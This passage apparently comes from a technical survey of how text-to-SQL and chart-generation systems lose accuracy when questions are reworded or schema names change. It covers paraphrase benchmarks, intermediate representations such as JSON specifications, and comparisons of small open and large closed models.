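The *SPENCE* study also included a better check on meaning. For 100 Spider questions, annotators compared the original with the paraphrases ranked 1, 5 and 10, without knowing the ranks. They judged more than 85% of the 300 pairs equivalent. The paraphrase changed or omitted something in the remaining pairs, which made up as much as 15% of the total, compared with the 2% that failed the similarity threshold in the SQL2NL paper.

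If 15% of the paraphrases are faulty, a model that answers 77% of the original questions correctly could lose up to about 11 points, so faulty paraphrases could account for much of the average loss. They are a weaker explanation for why the loss grows with distance, since the annotators found about as many of them at rank 1 as at rank 10.

Vocabulary does not seem to explain the growth either. When Safarzadeh and colleagues compared only paraphrases that shared a similar proportion of words with the original question, GPT-4o mini's accuracy still fell as the sentence structure became less like the original's. This is the clearest evidence that structure affects accuracy independently of vocabulary.

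The study's examples include both real errors and faulty questions. Here, all the questions concern a table called `singer` with columns for age and country:

| Question | Generated query | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "What are all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from?" (original) | `SELECT DISTINCT Country FROM singer WHERE Age > 20` | none |
| "What are the unique countries of singers who are older than 20?" | the same query without `DISTINCT` | repeated countries |
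| "Which unique countries are associated with singers aged over 20?" | the same query without `DISTINCT` | repeated countries |
| "From how many unique countries do singers with an age greater than 20 hail?" | `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT Country) FROM singer WHERE Age > 20` | the question asks for a number instead of a list |

In the second and third rows, the model found the right table and columns but ignored "unique". The original wording was "distinct", which is also the SQL keyword. In the last row, the rewording changed the meaning of the question. The model answered the new question correctly, but the scoring counted its answer as an error.

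### Large losses on Spider, small ones on BIRD

Paraphrasing lowers performance much less on BIRD than on Spider. In the SQL2NL paper, Llama 3.3 70B lost about 2 points on BIRD, compared with 10 on Spider. The same paper found no clear difference between original and paraphrased questions on FIBEN, a financial benchmark with many joins. In *SPENCE*, the losses on BIRD stayed near zero at every rank.

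*SPENCE* interprets this as a sign that models have memorized the older benchmark. A model that saw Spider's questions during training would do best on wording close to the originals and worse on more distant wording. The researchers measured the trend with the Kendall correlation between a paraphrase's rank and the change in accuracy. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy falls at every step.

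| Benchmark | Released | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 |

SParC and CoSQL consist of conversations, and the researchers reworded only the last question in each. The trend is stronger on older benchmarks, which fits the memorization explanation and agrees with the signs of exposure to Spider that Ranaldi and colleagues found in GPT-3.5. But Safarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as difficulty and annotation style.

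One such difference could hide a loss on BIRD. Answering a BIRD question often requires knowledge that the gold query contains, and a paraphrase written from the query can reveal it. For example, one original question about California schools refers to those under the "Elementary School District". The gold query expresses this as `DOC = '52'`, and all the paraphrases printed for the question contain the number 52. The model no longer has to work out which code the phrase refers to, so a paraphrase may be easier than the original even if its sentence structure is harder to follow.

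Faulty gold queries could have a similar effect. Another original question asks how many active and closed District Community Day Schools there are in Alpine County, but all ten printed paraphrases ask only about schools. If the gold query also leaves out the type of school, the paraphrases match it better than the original question. Such errors may be common, since Jin and colleagues found annotation errors in more than half of the BIRD examples they checked. Small losses on BIRD could therefore be the net result of some questions becoming easier and others harder.

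Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth expected the first of these effects, arguing that questions grounded in the schema should be easier on average, especially where the original was unclear. The paraphrases did about as well as the originals on BIRD, where the originals are often unclear. Most of Spider's original questions are already clear, so paraphrasing could do little to improve them and more to make them worse.

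### A different query from the same question

In *SQLStructEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took more care to avoid losing information. An LLM paraphrased 200 Spider questions, and people checked that each paraphrase kept the requested columns, calculations, filters, ordering and limits. Each model then wrote ten queries for every version of a question. The researchers compared the most frequent query structure for the paraphrases with that for the original, ignoring superficial differences such as spacing and alias names.

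At least one paraphrase changed the preferred structure for 180 of the 200 questions with GPT-5-mini and 39 with Gemini 3 Pro. Listing the tables or columns in a different order had less effect, changing the structure for 128 questions with GPT-5-mini and 13 with Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model that uses two structures about equally often can switch between them even when the input stays the same.

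The results don't measure a loss of accuracy, because different queries can be equally correct. `COUNT(*)` counts all rows and `COUNT(Singer_ID)` counts rows with an ID, so the two agree as long as every singer has one. Other differences appear only when the data change. For example, one query for the lowest-paid employee might return a single name, while another might return everyone with the lowest salary. Their results differ only if two or more people share that salary.

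### Typos and translation in newer models

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM NL2SQL Robustness*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 with about ten kinds of change to the question or the database environment. Some introduced character-level errors such as typos. Others changed word endings or tenses, or translated the question into Chinese and back. The researchers tested each model in two settings. In the single-pass setting, the model wrote the query directly, without examples. In the agentic setting, it used Spider-Agent to explore the database through a command line over several turns before answering.

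The models held up well under several of the changes, but typos and linguistic variation caused notable drops in accuracy. Typos did more harm in the single-pass setting, and linguistic variation did more in the agentic one. The paper shows the sizes of these drops in charts rather than a table, which makes them harder to compare with the point losses above.

The translations may also change a question's meaning. The researchers told the model to write a natural Chinese version, then an English one that captures the literal meaning of the Chinese. They also told it to list any nuances lost or gained, so they evidently expected some. Suppose a payroll database has both `sal_amt` and `bonus_amt`, and a user asks who has the highest salary. If back-translation turns this into "Who has the highest income?", a model might reasonably add the bonus. Part of the loss after back-translation could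 therefore come from different vocabulary or a changed meaning.

### Why agents might cope better with typos

An agent has more chances than a single-pass system to notice and repair a misspelling. If a user types "slaes", a single-pass system might filter on `'Slaes'` and return no rows. An agent would see the empty result, list the departments in the database and find `'Sales'`. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tested agents on a wider range of tasks and found them much less sensitive to errors in the user's wording than to errors in their tools' output. It attributes the difference to general knowledge, which a model can often use to work out what a user meant.

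A plausible misreading, such as a query for salary plus bonus, is harder to detect because nothing signals the error, and the agent may base later steps on that misreading. Outside databases, *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* compared paraphrases and synonyms with formatting and reordering changes in ten models working on mathematics and multi-step questions. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer more often, by an average of 19.7 points after adjustment for severity. This supports the idea that agents are sensitive to how a request is worded, though a changed answer is not necessarily wrong, and a formatting change is milder than a typo.

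But Tu and colleagues tested the two settings on different benchmarks, so the contrast may have nothing to do with agents. Questions with many conditions contain more details that a translation could blur, and a model that can barely answer a question may fail after a small change. If the agentic benchmark had more questions of either kind, linguistic variation would cause more errors on it whether or not the model worked as an agent. Running both settings on the same questions would separate the two explanations.

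The study's results may also become outdated quickly. The researchers included GPT-4.1 in the agentic test as an example of an earlier model, but its accuracy was too low for a comparison of wordings to mean much. The four main models came out between late 2025 and early 2026, and the relative effects of typos and rewording could already be different for the models that have replaced them.

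## How a wrong match passes through intermediate representations into code

A model that misreads a word in a question may write the error into SQL, where the user is unlikely to find it. Some systems have the model write an intermediate representation first, which a program or a second prompt then turns into code. This can make the model's task easier, and it lets software or a person check how the model read the question. But the model also has another set of terms to get right.

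### Simplified SQL, chart queries and JSON

IRNet, one of the early systems that lost accuracy on Spider-Syn, wrote its queries in SemQL, the simplified SQL from 2019 that leaves out joins and grouping. People rarely mention joins when they ask a question, so a conversion program adds them afterward by finding the shortest chain of links between the tables in the query. NatSQL, from 2021, also removes most nested queries. Leaving aside the rule about dates, the payroll question "who's making the most in sales right now?" would look roughly like this in NatSQL:

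```sql
SELECT EMP.nm
WHERE DEPT.dept_nm = 'Sales'
ORDER BY PAY.sal_amt DESC
LIMIT 1
```

The conversion program finds columns from EMP, DEPT and PAY, so it joins those three tables. The model can no longer get the joins wrong directly, but the joins depend on how it matched the question's words to columns. If the model misses the department condition, the simplified query contains no column from DEPT, and the program leaves that table out of the SQL.

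Systems that draw charts often use a chart query, which puts a chart type in front of an SQL-like query:

```
Visualize BAR SELECT dept_cd, COUNT(emp_no) FROM EMP GROUP BY dept_cd
```

Another program translates this for a charting tool such as Vega-Lite or ECharts.

A specification in JSON, a common text format for structured data, lists the parts of a request as labelled properties. The specification's designers choose the labels, so it can cover requests that are awkward to express in SQL, such as what-if questions.

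### "Sales" in a JSON specification

In an invented JSON format, the correct specification for the payroll question might be:

```json
{
  "return":  ["EMP.nm"],
  "filter":  [{"column": "DEPT.dept_nm", "op": "=", "value": "Sales"}],
  "rank_by": {"column": "PAY.sal_amt", "order": "desc", "keep": 1},
  "as_of":   {"column": "PAY.eff_dt", "date": "today"}
}
```

Suppose the model takes "sales" as a second reference to salary but handles the date correctly. It writes the same specification with an empty filter, `"filter": []`. The compiler, a program that turns each property into a fixed piece of SQL, then produces:

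```sql
SELECT e.nm
FROM EMP e
JOIN PAY p ON p.emp_no = e.emp_no
WHERE p.eff_dt = (SELECT MAX(p2.eff_dt)
                  FROM PAY p2
                  WHERE p2.emp_no = e.emp_no
                    AND p2.eff_dt <= CURRENT_DATE)
ORDER BY p.sal_amt DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

This returns Lindqvist, the engineer, instead of Banerjee. The compiler worked correctly and passed the model's error on unchanged.

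Other wrong matches for "sales" are easier to catch:

| What the model writes for "sales" | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| A filter on `EMP.department`, which doesn't exist | comparing column names with the schema |
| The filter `PAY.sal_amt = 'Sales'` | comparing data types, since the column holds numbers |
| The filter `DEPT.dept_nm = 'sales'`, in lower case | looking up the stored values |
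| No filter | none |

The first three errors conflict with the schema or the data, but an empty filter does not. Because an empty filter would be correct for a question about the whole company, software that checks only the specification and the database can't tell whether it is a mistake.

A stricter format can expose some omissions. *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes a JSON plan using 25 predefined operations, and a program checks the plan before compiling it into Python. During development, the sort direction was optional and had a default, so some tasks that asked for descending order got wrongly ordered output, which still passed the tests. Harikumar made the direction a required parameter, and the checker now rejects any plan without one. The payroll format could likewise require a `department` property. The model would then have to write "all"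 or "Sales", and a manager who can't read SQL might notice the wrong one, although the checker would accept either.

Running the query catches only errors that make it fail. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends SQL back to the model for correction when the database reports an error, such as a missing column, or when the query takes too long. On simple questions, this raised the share of Claude Opus 4.6's queries that returned exactly the right rows from 84% to 94%. A query like the one above would not trigger the correction, because it runs normally.

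### Chart queries with reworded questions and renamed columns

The clearest measurement of how vocabulary affects an intermediate representation, though now fairly old, comes from Lu, Song and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-Visualization Translation against Lexical and Phrasal Variability*. They took 1,182 questions from nvBench, a benchmark for chart queries based on Spider, and used ChatGPT to reword them and replace most of their nouns with synonyms. They also gave the columns new names with similar meanings, then corrected the results by hand. The new benchmark, nvBench-Rob, tests each change alone and both together.

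RGVisNet, the best earlier system, had trained on the original nvBench. Its scores were:

| Test | Chart type correct | Axes correct | Whole query correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original nvBench | – | – | 85.17% |
| Questions reworded | 96.37% | 70.12% | 45.87% |
| Columns renamed | 98.33% | 60.83% | 44.91% |
| Both | 96.76% | 34.07% | 24.81% |

Each change lowered the score by about 40 points, and the two together lowered it by 60. The system almost always chose the right type of chart, even when it put the wrong columns on the axes. Early text-to-SQL systems failed in much the same way on Spider-Syn.

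Part of the loss came from memorized column names. The test used databases that the systems had seen in training, and RGVisNet sometimes wrote the old names after the researchers had renamed the columns. In one example, it wrote `FIRST_NAME` and `DEPARTMENT_ID` instead of `Fname` and `Dept_ID`, and no chart appeared. Checking the names against the schema would have caught this error.

Lu and colleagues also built a system called GRED, which uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a chart query and then revise it:

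1. It finds the ten training questions most similar to the user's and drafts a chart query from those examples.
2. It finds the ten training queries most similar to the draft and adjusts the draft to their style.
3. It compares the draft with a written description of the database and replaces column names that don't fit.

The researchers removed steps to see what each one contributed. These are the scores for the whole query:

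| Steps used | Questions reworded | Columns renamed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.77% | 42.13% | 36.46% |
| 1 and 2 | 61.68% | 42.47% | 38.57% |
| 1 and 3 | 61.08% | 62.10% | 51.90% |
| All three | 59.98% | 61.93% | 54.85% |

When only the questions had changed, adding the later steps to the first slightly lowered accuracy. When the columns had changed, the third step added about 20 points, but some of the errors it fixed came from the first step, because the examples there still contained the old column names. The result shows that a model can correct names in a chart query if it has a description of the database, but it is a less reliable estimate of how much this would help a system that started without outdated examples.

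Flaws in nvBench probably carried over into the new test. *VisEval* (2024) found nvBench questions that fit columns in two tables, and others that didn't state a chart type although the reference answer required a pie chart. Rewording may have made this worse, since Lu and colleagues also removed words that signalled how to group the data. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have been reasonable.

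### From synonyms to missing information

Later benchmarks focus on unclear or incorrect requests. *nvBench 2.0* (2025) has 7,878 ambiguous questions with 24,076 acceptable charts, about three per question. *VisInteract* (2026) has 1,098 requests that are ambiguous, leave out details or contain factual errors, such as a reference to a nonexistent column.

*VisInteract* compares two systems that generate chart code. One wrote Python directly and corrected errors that stopped the code from running. The other, nvAgent, wrote a chart query that was then translated into Python. Both used Qwen3.5-flash, and neither could ask the user questions.

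| System | Chart appeared | Every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Python | 95.54% | 7.38% |
| nvAgent, through a chart query | 66.67% | 1.64% |

The chart query did not help here, and the translation probably caused additional failures. However, nvAgent was designed to produce chart queries, which may not have expressed everything the test required. The low scores also reflect missing information as well as misread words, because the requests left out details neither system could have known. With the same model, an agent that could question a simulated user met every requirement in 29.05% of cases.

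The best recent evidence on terminology mismatch in code-writing agents comes from *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It tested eight models that analysed spreadsheets and other data files by writing and running code, without a required intermediate representation. Replacing an important column header with a synonym was among the least damaging of twelve changes that left the correct answer the same. More harmful changes included spreading the data over several sheets and adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations.

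The same models did very badly when two columns with different meanings had the same header. (A database table can't have two columns with the same name, but a spreadsheet can.) The right response was to refuse or ask which column the user meant. No model averaged more than 2.16% on this test, which scored a full refusal as 100% and a partial one as 50%. Shi and colleagues also examined cases where a model should have refused, for this or any other reason, but did not. In 74.8% of them, the model gave an unsupported answer without mentioning a problem. Current models can often match a synonym to its column, but they rarely notice when a name fits two columns.

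### Specifications for what-if questions

An intermediate representation can also contain errors that don't involve names. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as what would happen to customer churn if complaints fell by half. To answer such a question, a system has to build a predictive model from the data, change some of the model's inputs and show the effect on an outcome, usually with sliders and charts.

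In their system, a language model writes a JSON specification with properties for the outcome, the goal, the subset of data, the changes and any limits. A compiler turns the specification into the interactive display, and the same specification always gives the same display. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote specifications for 405 questions about five public datasets, 1,215 in total. The models also received each question's analysis type, which the researchers had checked.

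Of the 1,215 specifications, 637 (52.42%) were correct. Of the 578 faulty ones, 58 did not compile and 520 compiled but misstated the request. A calculation from Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, separates these two kinds of failure:

overall accuracy = share that runs × share of those that are correct.

Of the specifications, 95.2% compiled, and 55.1% of those were correct, for an overall accuracy of 52.4%. If the rest had also compiled and been correct at the same rate, accuracy would have risen by less than three points. Nearly all the possible improvement was therefore in fixing errors that a format check can't detect.

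Few of the individual errors counted in the paper involved choosing the wrong column. A specification could contain more than one error, and the paper's table lists only some of the error categories.

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Wrong column for the outcome or an input | 9 |
| Misunderstood column or value in a filter | 14 |
| Wrong type of analysis | 57 |
| Wrong or incomplete subset of the data | 44 |
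| Wrong goal, such as minimising instead of maximising | 32 |
| Property that doesn't exist in the format | 23 |

In some filter errors, the model used a word such as "Transactional" for an email type stored as a number, which is a vocabulary problem like the `'SLS'` example in the payroll database. Most of the other errors concerned what the user wanted to do with the data. For example, one question was about what would happen if a score increased by 0.5. The model chose the right column but set the score to 0.5 instead of adding 0.5 to it.

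These figures don't show that names rarely matter in general, because the datasets were small and public, and the people and the model that wrote the questions knew what each one contained. The models still had to make some difficult matches, such as "churn" to a column called `Exited`. A company database with thousands of abbreviated columns would probably cause many more of these errors.

### What targeted repair required

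Gathani and colleagues then asked each model to repair its faulty specifications. The repair prompt named the type of error, explained how to fix it and gave two or three worked examples. This reduced the number of faulty specifications from 578 to 238 and raised accuracy to 80.42%.

However, people had already compared every specification with the correct interpretation and identified the errors. Models could not do this reliably. When asked only whether a specification contained an error, they were right 64% of the time, and they reported errors more often than human annotators. Their diagnoses of specific error types agreed only weakly with the annotators' diagnoses. The 80.42% is therefore what a system might achieve with a reviewer who knows what the user meant and can recognise the mistake.

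Repair also introduced new errors because models sometimes changed correct parts of the specification, for example by replacing the property that changes a value with one that selects a subset of the data. The researchers suggest letting the model edit only the faulty property.

### The same kind of question without a specification

In a separate experiment, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each received 150 questions from the same benchmark and wrote the code for the whole interactive display directly. Depending on the model, 17.3% to 44.7% of attempts produced no working display, and 35.5% to 81.9% of the working displays misrepresented at least one part of the question. Goals and limits were among the parts most often misrepresented, while the models chose the outcome column relatively reliably.

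One question asked how much two kinds of online advertising exposure would have to increase for sales to exceed $950,000, considering only certain weeks. GPT-5's display gave $933,027 as the highest possible figure and reported that the target was out of reach. When the researchers compiled a specification of the same request, the predicted sales were $1,253,612. GPT-5's code used the right columns, but it trained the predictive model on weeks that the question excluded and tried too narrow a set of increases. The display looked complete, so a user would have had to read the code to find either problem.

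Gathani and colleagues describe their experiments on specifications and direct code as complementary rather than comparable, so the results don't show that specifications are more accurate. The specification experiment used more questions and a different version of Claude, and it gave the models worked examples and the type of analysis. People scored the specifications, while an automated judge scored most of the displays. The researchers found that models misread goals, limits and subsets in both experiments, but the specification made these mistakes easier for a reviewer to find.

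### Column names in generated programs

Names caused more trouble in the *PlanCompiler* experiments, where programs had to carry data through several steps. Harikumar compared this restricted system with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote programs without restrictions. The 300 tasks included reading a file, filtering it, storing it in a database and exporting a result. PlanCompiler completed 278 tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 202 and Claude completed 187.

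Harikumar sorted GPT-4.1's 98 failures by cause. In about 45%, the program gave a column of counts a name such as `occurrences` or `frequency` when the test required `count`. In about another 20%, the program referred to a column that wasn't in the file, such as `OrderID`. About 8% involved names that changed between steps, such as a table that the program created under one name and later looked up under another. The remaining failures came mainly from outdated or nonexistent libraries and functions.

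The largest category is weak evidence about whether the analysis was right. A person reading the output would probably accept `frequency` as a heading, but another program that needs `count` would fail. The test also favoured PlanCompiler, because its counting operation always uses the name `count`. Invented and drifting names are more serious, and together account for about 27 of GPT-4.1's 98 failures. Many of these failures would be visible, since a program usually stops when it can't find a column or variable.

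PlanCompiler failed in 22 cases. In nine, the plan connected incompatible operations, and the checker rejected it before any code ran. In the other 13, the model put its own SQL into a parameter that accepts any query, instead of using the counting operation. These programs ran without an error but produced a column called `COUNT(*)`, so the naming problem recurred in the one place where the model could still write its own code.

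### Easier to inspect, but another vocabulary to learn

The specifications in the Gathani study show that an additional vocabulary gives models more terms to get wrong. Models chose the wrong outcome or input column nine times but invented properties such as `relativeTo` 23 times. The most frequent single error was confusing `target` with `value`, two of the format's terms. Someone who writes SQL directly never has to learn that distinction. Better labels or more examples might prevent some of these mistakes. The small models covered in the next section have particular trouble keeping to a required format.

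Beiser and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the choice of representation matters, though they worked with logic puzzles rather than databases. Seven models translated the same problems into four formal languages, and a program then solved the translated problems. Average accuracy ranged from 45.8% for Pyke, a language of if-then rules, to 65.3% for standard logical notation. The best language also differed between models, so a company that switches models may need to test its choice of format again.

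A fixed format can fail silently too. *GLARE* compared its language model with a simpler program that used a hand-written list of synonyms to choose among query templates. When a user typed a word that wasn't on the list, the program chose a wrong template without reporting a problem.

Less formal intermediate steps partly avoid this drawback. For harder questions, Estévez and colleagues had models write a plan in ordinary language before the SQL. With this and the other steps in their system, five of the six leading models ranked higher than when they wrote SQL directly, while Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well either way. For Claude Opus 4.6, the cost of a test run rose from $1.55 to $2.87. Software can't check a prose plan as strictly as a JSON specification, but a user may find the plan easier to read.

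The evidence supports using an intermediate representation to check the model's interpretation. The evidence that the representation makes that interpretation more accurate is much weaker, because none of these studies compared the same models, given the same questions and help, with and without one. Gathani and colleagues also did not test whether ordinary users could read a specification and find the errors.

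Whether users can check a specification depends partly on the database. In the payroll example, the manager might notice an empty department filter. But if the specification contained `flg3 = 1`, where `flg3` is the undocumented column for raises awaiting approval, the manager would find it no easier to check than the SQL. A specification that uses the schema's identifiers is only as readable as those identifiers, unless the system also displays business terms from a semantic layer.

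## Whether and why smaller open models lose more accuracy

An organisation that can't send its data to an outside provider has to run a language model itself, and may have hardware only for a small one. The view that small open models lose more accuracy than frontier models combines three claims: they score lower overall, they lose more when the wording of a question or the names in a schema change, and they do so because they are small, not because they are open. There is strong evidence that they score lower overall, but the evidence that they lose more when wording or names change is mixed.

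### Lower scores overall

In *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, Beskorovainyi (2026) gave several open models the same prompt for 1,534 BIRD questions. Qwen2.5-Coder's execution accuracy was 42.6% with 7 billion parameters, 52.0% with 14 billion and 54.9% with 32 billion. The gain from 14 to 32 billion is uncertain because the largest version ran on different hardware and software, and the margin of error for the gain includes zero. The older Code Llama scored 23.7% with 7 billion parameters and 26.3% with 13 billion, so even its larger version was much less accurate than the smallest Qwen model.

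The gap between small and large models varies widely across benchmarks. *UniQL* (2026) reports averages across 16 SQL dialects of 42.3% for Qwen3-4B, 44.2% for Qwen3-8B and 48.1% for the larger DeepSeek-v4-flash. On the simple queries of *LLMSQL* (2025), the largest models often led small open ones by 30 to 60 points. Part of that lead reflects unfamiliarity with the benchmark's style, as a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model rose from 20.6% to 53.4% when the prompt included five examples.

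Training can make up for much of the accuracy a model loses by being small. *SLM-SQL* (2025) reports 67.1% on BIRD for a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, twelve points more than Beskorovainyi measured for the largest Qwen2.5-Coder. However, the SLM-SQL system generates 16 queries per question and uses a second model to merge and revise them, while Beskorovainyi's figure comes from a single query per question.

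In *DARE-BENCH*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3 on data-science tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 4.39 to 37.40, above the 32-billion-parameter model's 23.25 before this training. But supervised training raised the larger model's score by a factor of 1.83, to about 42.5, so it still scored higher after both were trained.

### Similar losses from synonyms

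A model can score lower than another without losing more accuracy when questions are reworded. The fairest test compares several sizes of one model family on the same questions before and after rewording. *OmniSQL* reports scores that allow this comparison for five open families. The table shows how many points each model lost between Spider and Spider-Syn, and what share of its Spider score that was.

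| Family | Parameters (billions) | Gap (points) | Share of starting score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7, 14, 32 | 10.3, 9.9, 7.8 | 14%, 13%, 10% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, 14, 32, 72 | 11.2, 8.4, 7.9, 9.8 | 17%, 13%, 11%, 13% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 8.7, 10.6 | 14%, 15% |
| Granite Code | 8, 20, 34 | 13.5, 13.4, 14.3 | 23%, 20%, 20% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 6.7, 33 | 13.3, 12.5 | 21%, 19% |

Model size had no consistent effect on how much accuracy was lost. The loss shrank with size in Qwen2.5-Coder, grew in Llama 3.1 and barely changed in Granite Code. Among the closed models, GPT-4o mini lost 9.9 points and GPT-4o lost 11.3. Model family mattered more, since the smallest models in the table lost between 8.7 and 13.5 points. One point is about ten questions, so most differences within a family are too small to interpret.

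The conclusion also depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the starting score. The smallest model lost the largest share in four of the five families, partly because it started lower. Dave and colleagues are referring to relative loss when they write that smaller models declined more in the SQL2NL experiment. Llama 3.1 8B also lost about twice as many points as the 70-billion-parameter model in that experiment, but each model answered paraphrases it had written itself.

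*SPFT-SQL* (2025) gives more support for an effect of model size. After fine-tuning with that paper's method, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 87.7% on Spider to 78.4% on Spider-Syn, while the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 87.8% to 81.7%. On Spider-DK, though, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions both scored 75.5%, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 77.0%.

Cryptic column names, however, may hurt smaller open models more. In SNAILS, Phind-CodeLlama's accuracy depended more on readable names than Gemini 1.5's did, but the two models differ in far more than size.

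*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) compared three sizes of Qwen3 embedding model, a type of model that search systems use to find text with a similar meaning. The larger ones generally lost less retrieval quality on altered queries. The benefit of size was weaker and less consistent for paraphrases than for superficial changes.

A small model can also avoid the loss almost entirely, as the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained by Fu and colleagues did on the Spider variants.

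### Large open models beside closed ones

If openness itself reduced accuracy, large open models should also score lower than closed ones. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the execution accuracy of both kinds on 1,066 questions about finance, personnel and other company business. Most of the questions depend on private business rules, which the researchers supplied either in a long document or as a short extract.

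| Model | Weights | Long document | Short extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | open | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 13.3% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 11.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 11.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 9.9% | 12.8% |

GLM 5.1 was within half a point of the best closed model in both columns, while Kimi K2.6 came last. An open model can evidently match closed ones. But Liao and colleagues did not reword the questions, so their scores don't measure whether open models lose more accuracy when the wording changes. On Spider-Syn, the open DeepSeek-V3 lost less than GPT-4o, which is also evidence against openness as a cause of larger losses. Both comparisons predate the open models released in the second half of 2026.

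### Thinner knowledge of words and abbreviations

A small model has less capacity to store facts, so it may know fewer synonyms and abbreviations. Spider-DK partly tests this, because about half of its questions require unstated knowledge. *OmniSQL* scored models on Spider-DK the same way as on Spider's ordinary test set. The table shows how many more points the largest model in each family scored than the smallest.

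| Family | Gain on Spider's test set | Gain on Spider-DK |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.2 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 12.1 | 12.5 |
| Granite Code | 9.5 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 3.8 | 8.1 |

Increasing model size improved accuracy more on Spider-DK than on the ordinary test set in every family, though the difference was negligible for Llama. This fits the idea that larger models have more of the unstated background knowledge the questions require. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different questions, and scores on the ordinary test set were already high, leaving less room for improvement.

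*Finding the Right Tables and Columns* (2026) tested abbreviations more directly, using embedding models that search for columns. Of the columns the gold queries needed, 71% had abbreviations or codes as names, such as `mtbfh`. A model with 0.3 billion parameters left 15.7% of the needed columns out of its first 1,000 results, compared with 5.5% for a model with 8 billion.

After the researchers adapted the small model to the collection of schemas, its failure rate fell to 8.8%. It also ranked columns with code-like names better than the unadapted 8-billion-parameter model did. The small model had therefore lacked information that it could learn. Models that write SQL may behave differently, since they process the whole question and schema together.

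### Fine-tuning on questions that repeat the schema

Fine-tuning a small open model is an inexpensive way to improve its SQL, so many of the small models in these studies were fine-tuned. If the training questions repeat the column names, as Spider's usually do, a model may learn to rely on that overlap.

The results in *OmniSQL* fit this explanation. Its training widened the Spider-Syn gap only slightly for the 7-billion-parameter model, but from 9.9 to 12.4 points for the 14-billion model and from 7.8 to 11.2 for the 32-billion model. The two larger models also scored slightly lower on Spider-DK than before training, which the paper attributes to the original models' broader general knowledge. Because the gap widened most for the largest model, the problem seems to come from the training rather than from a lack of size. However, the paper did not directly test whether the trained models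 relied more on shared words.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a related cause, too little variety in the training data, for the accuracy their fine-tuned open models lost when schemas changed. After training on altered schemas, these models scored higher than the GPT models on the altered tests. Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model sensitive to vocabulary, since the 9-billion-parameter model in *GLARE* lost no accuracy to synonyms in its narrow subject.

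After ordinary fine-tuning, Fu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model made 211 errors on Spider's development set. Wrong columns were the most common error on all but the easiest questions. Their own method also trains the model on comparisons between correct and nearly correct SQL. Leaving out these comparisons while keeping the same data lowered accuracy on Spider's test set by 8.8 points. The model's size did not change, so the difference came from the training method.

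### Long schemas

A longer schema contains more names that a model could confuse. *Database Context Compression for Text-to-SQL on Real-World Large Databases* (2026) shows the effect of schema length on three large models given full schemas from Spider 2.0. Length is measured in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes.

| Model | About 9,600 tokens | About 166,000 tokens | About 2.6 million tokens |
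|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | 28.6% | 9.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.1% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% | 12.6% | 0% |

All three models lost about two thirds of their accuracy between the first column and the second, and the longest schemas were presumably too large for any of them to process. Long schemas are therefore a general problem, although the test included no small models.

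For small models, the evidence is less clear. Beskorovainyi found that removing tables that looked irrelevant to the question never significantly improved any model's accuracy. BIRD's databases are fairly small, so prompt length may not have been a problem. Irrelevant tables in the prompt did reduce the accuracy of the small models tested by Zhang and colleagues, but mostly because the models' training had not included any.

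*Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 35 billion parameters on data from a long-running British survey. Success was lower on longer prompts (correlation −0.75). But the prompts were long because they described complicated survey data, so the complexity may have caused the failures.

### Wrong names and unchecked values

VayuBench tests whether open models can write Python to answer questions about air quality. Sustainability Lab's *Benchmark Results* cover 13 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Wrong column names were the most common cause of failed programs. The third column of the table below is the share of programs that ran minus the share that gave the right answer.

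| Model | Failed because of a column name | Ran but gave a wrong answer | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 49% | 39% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 25% | 40% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 5% | 21% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 20% | 78% |

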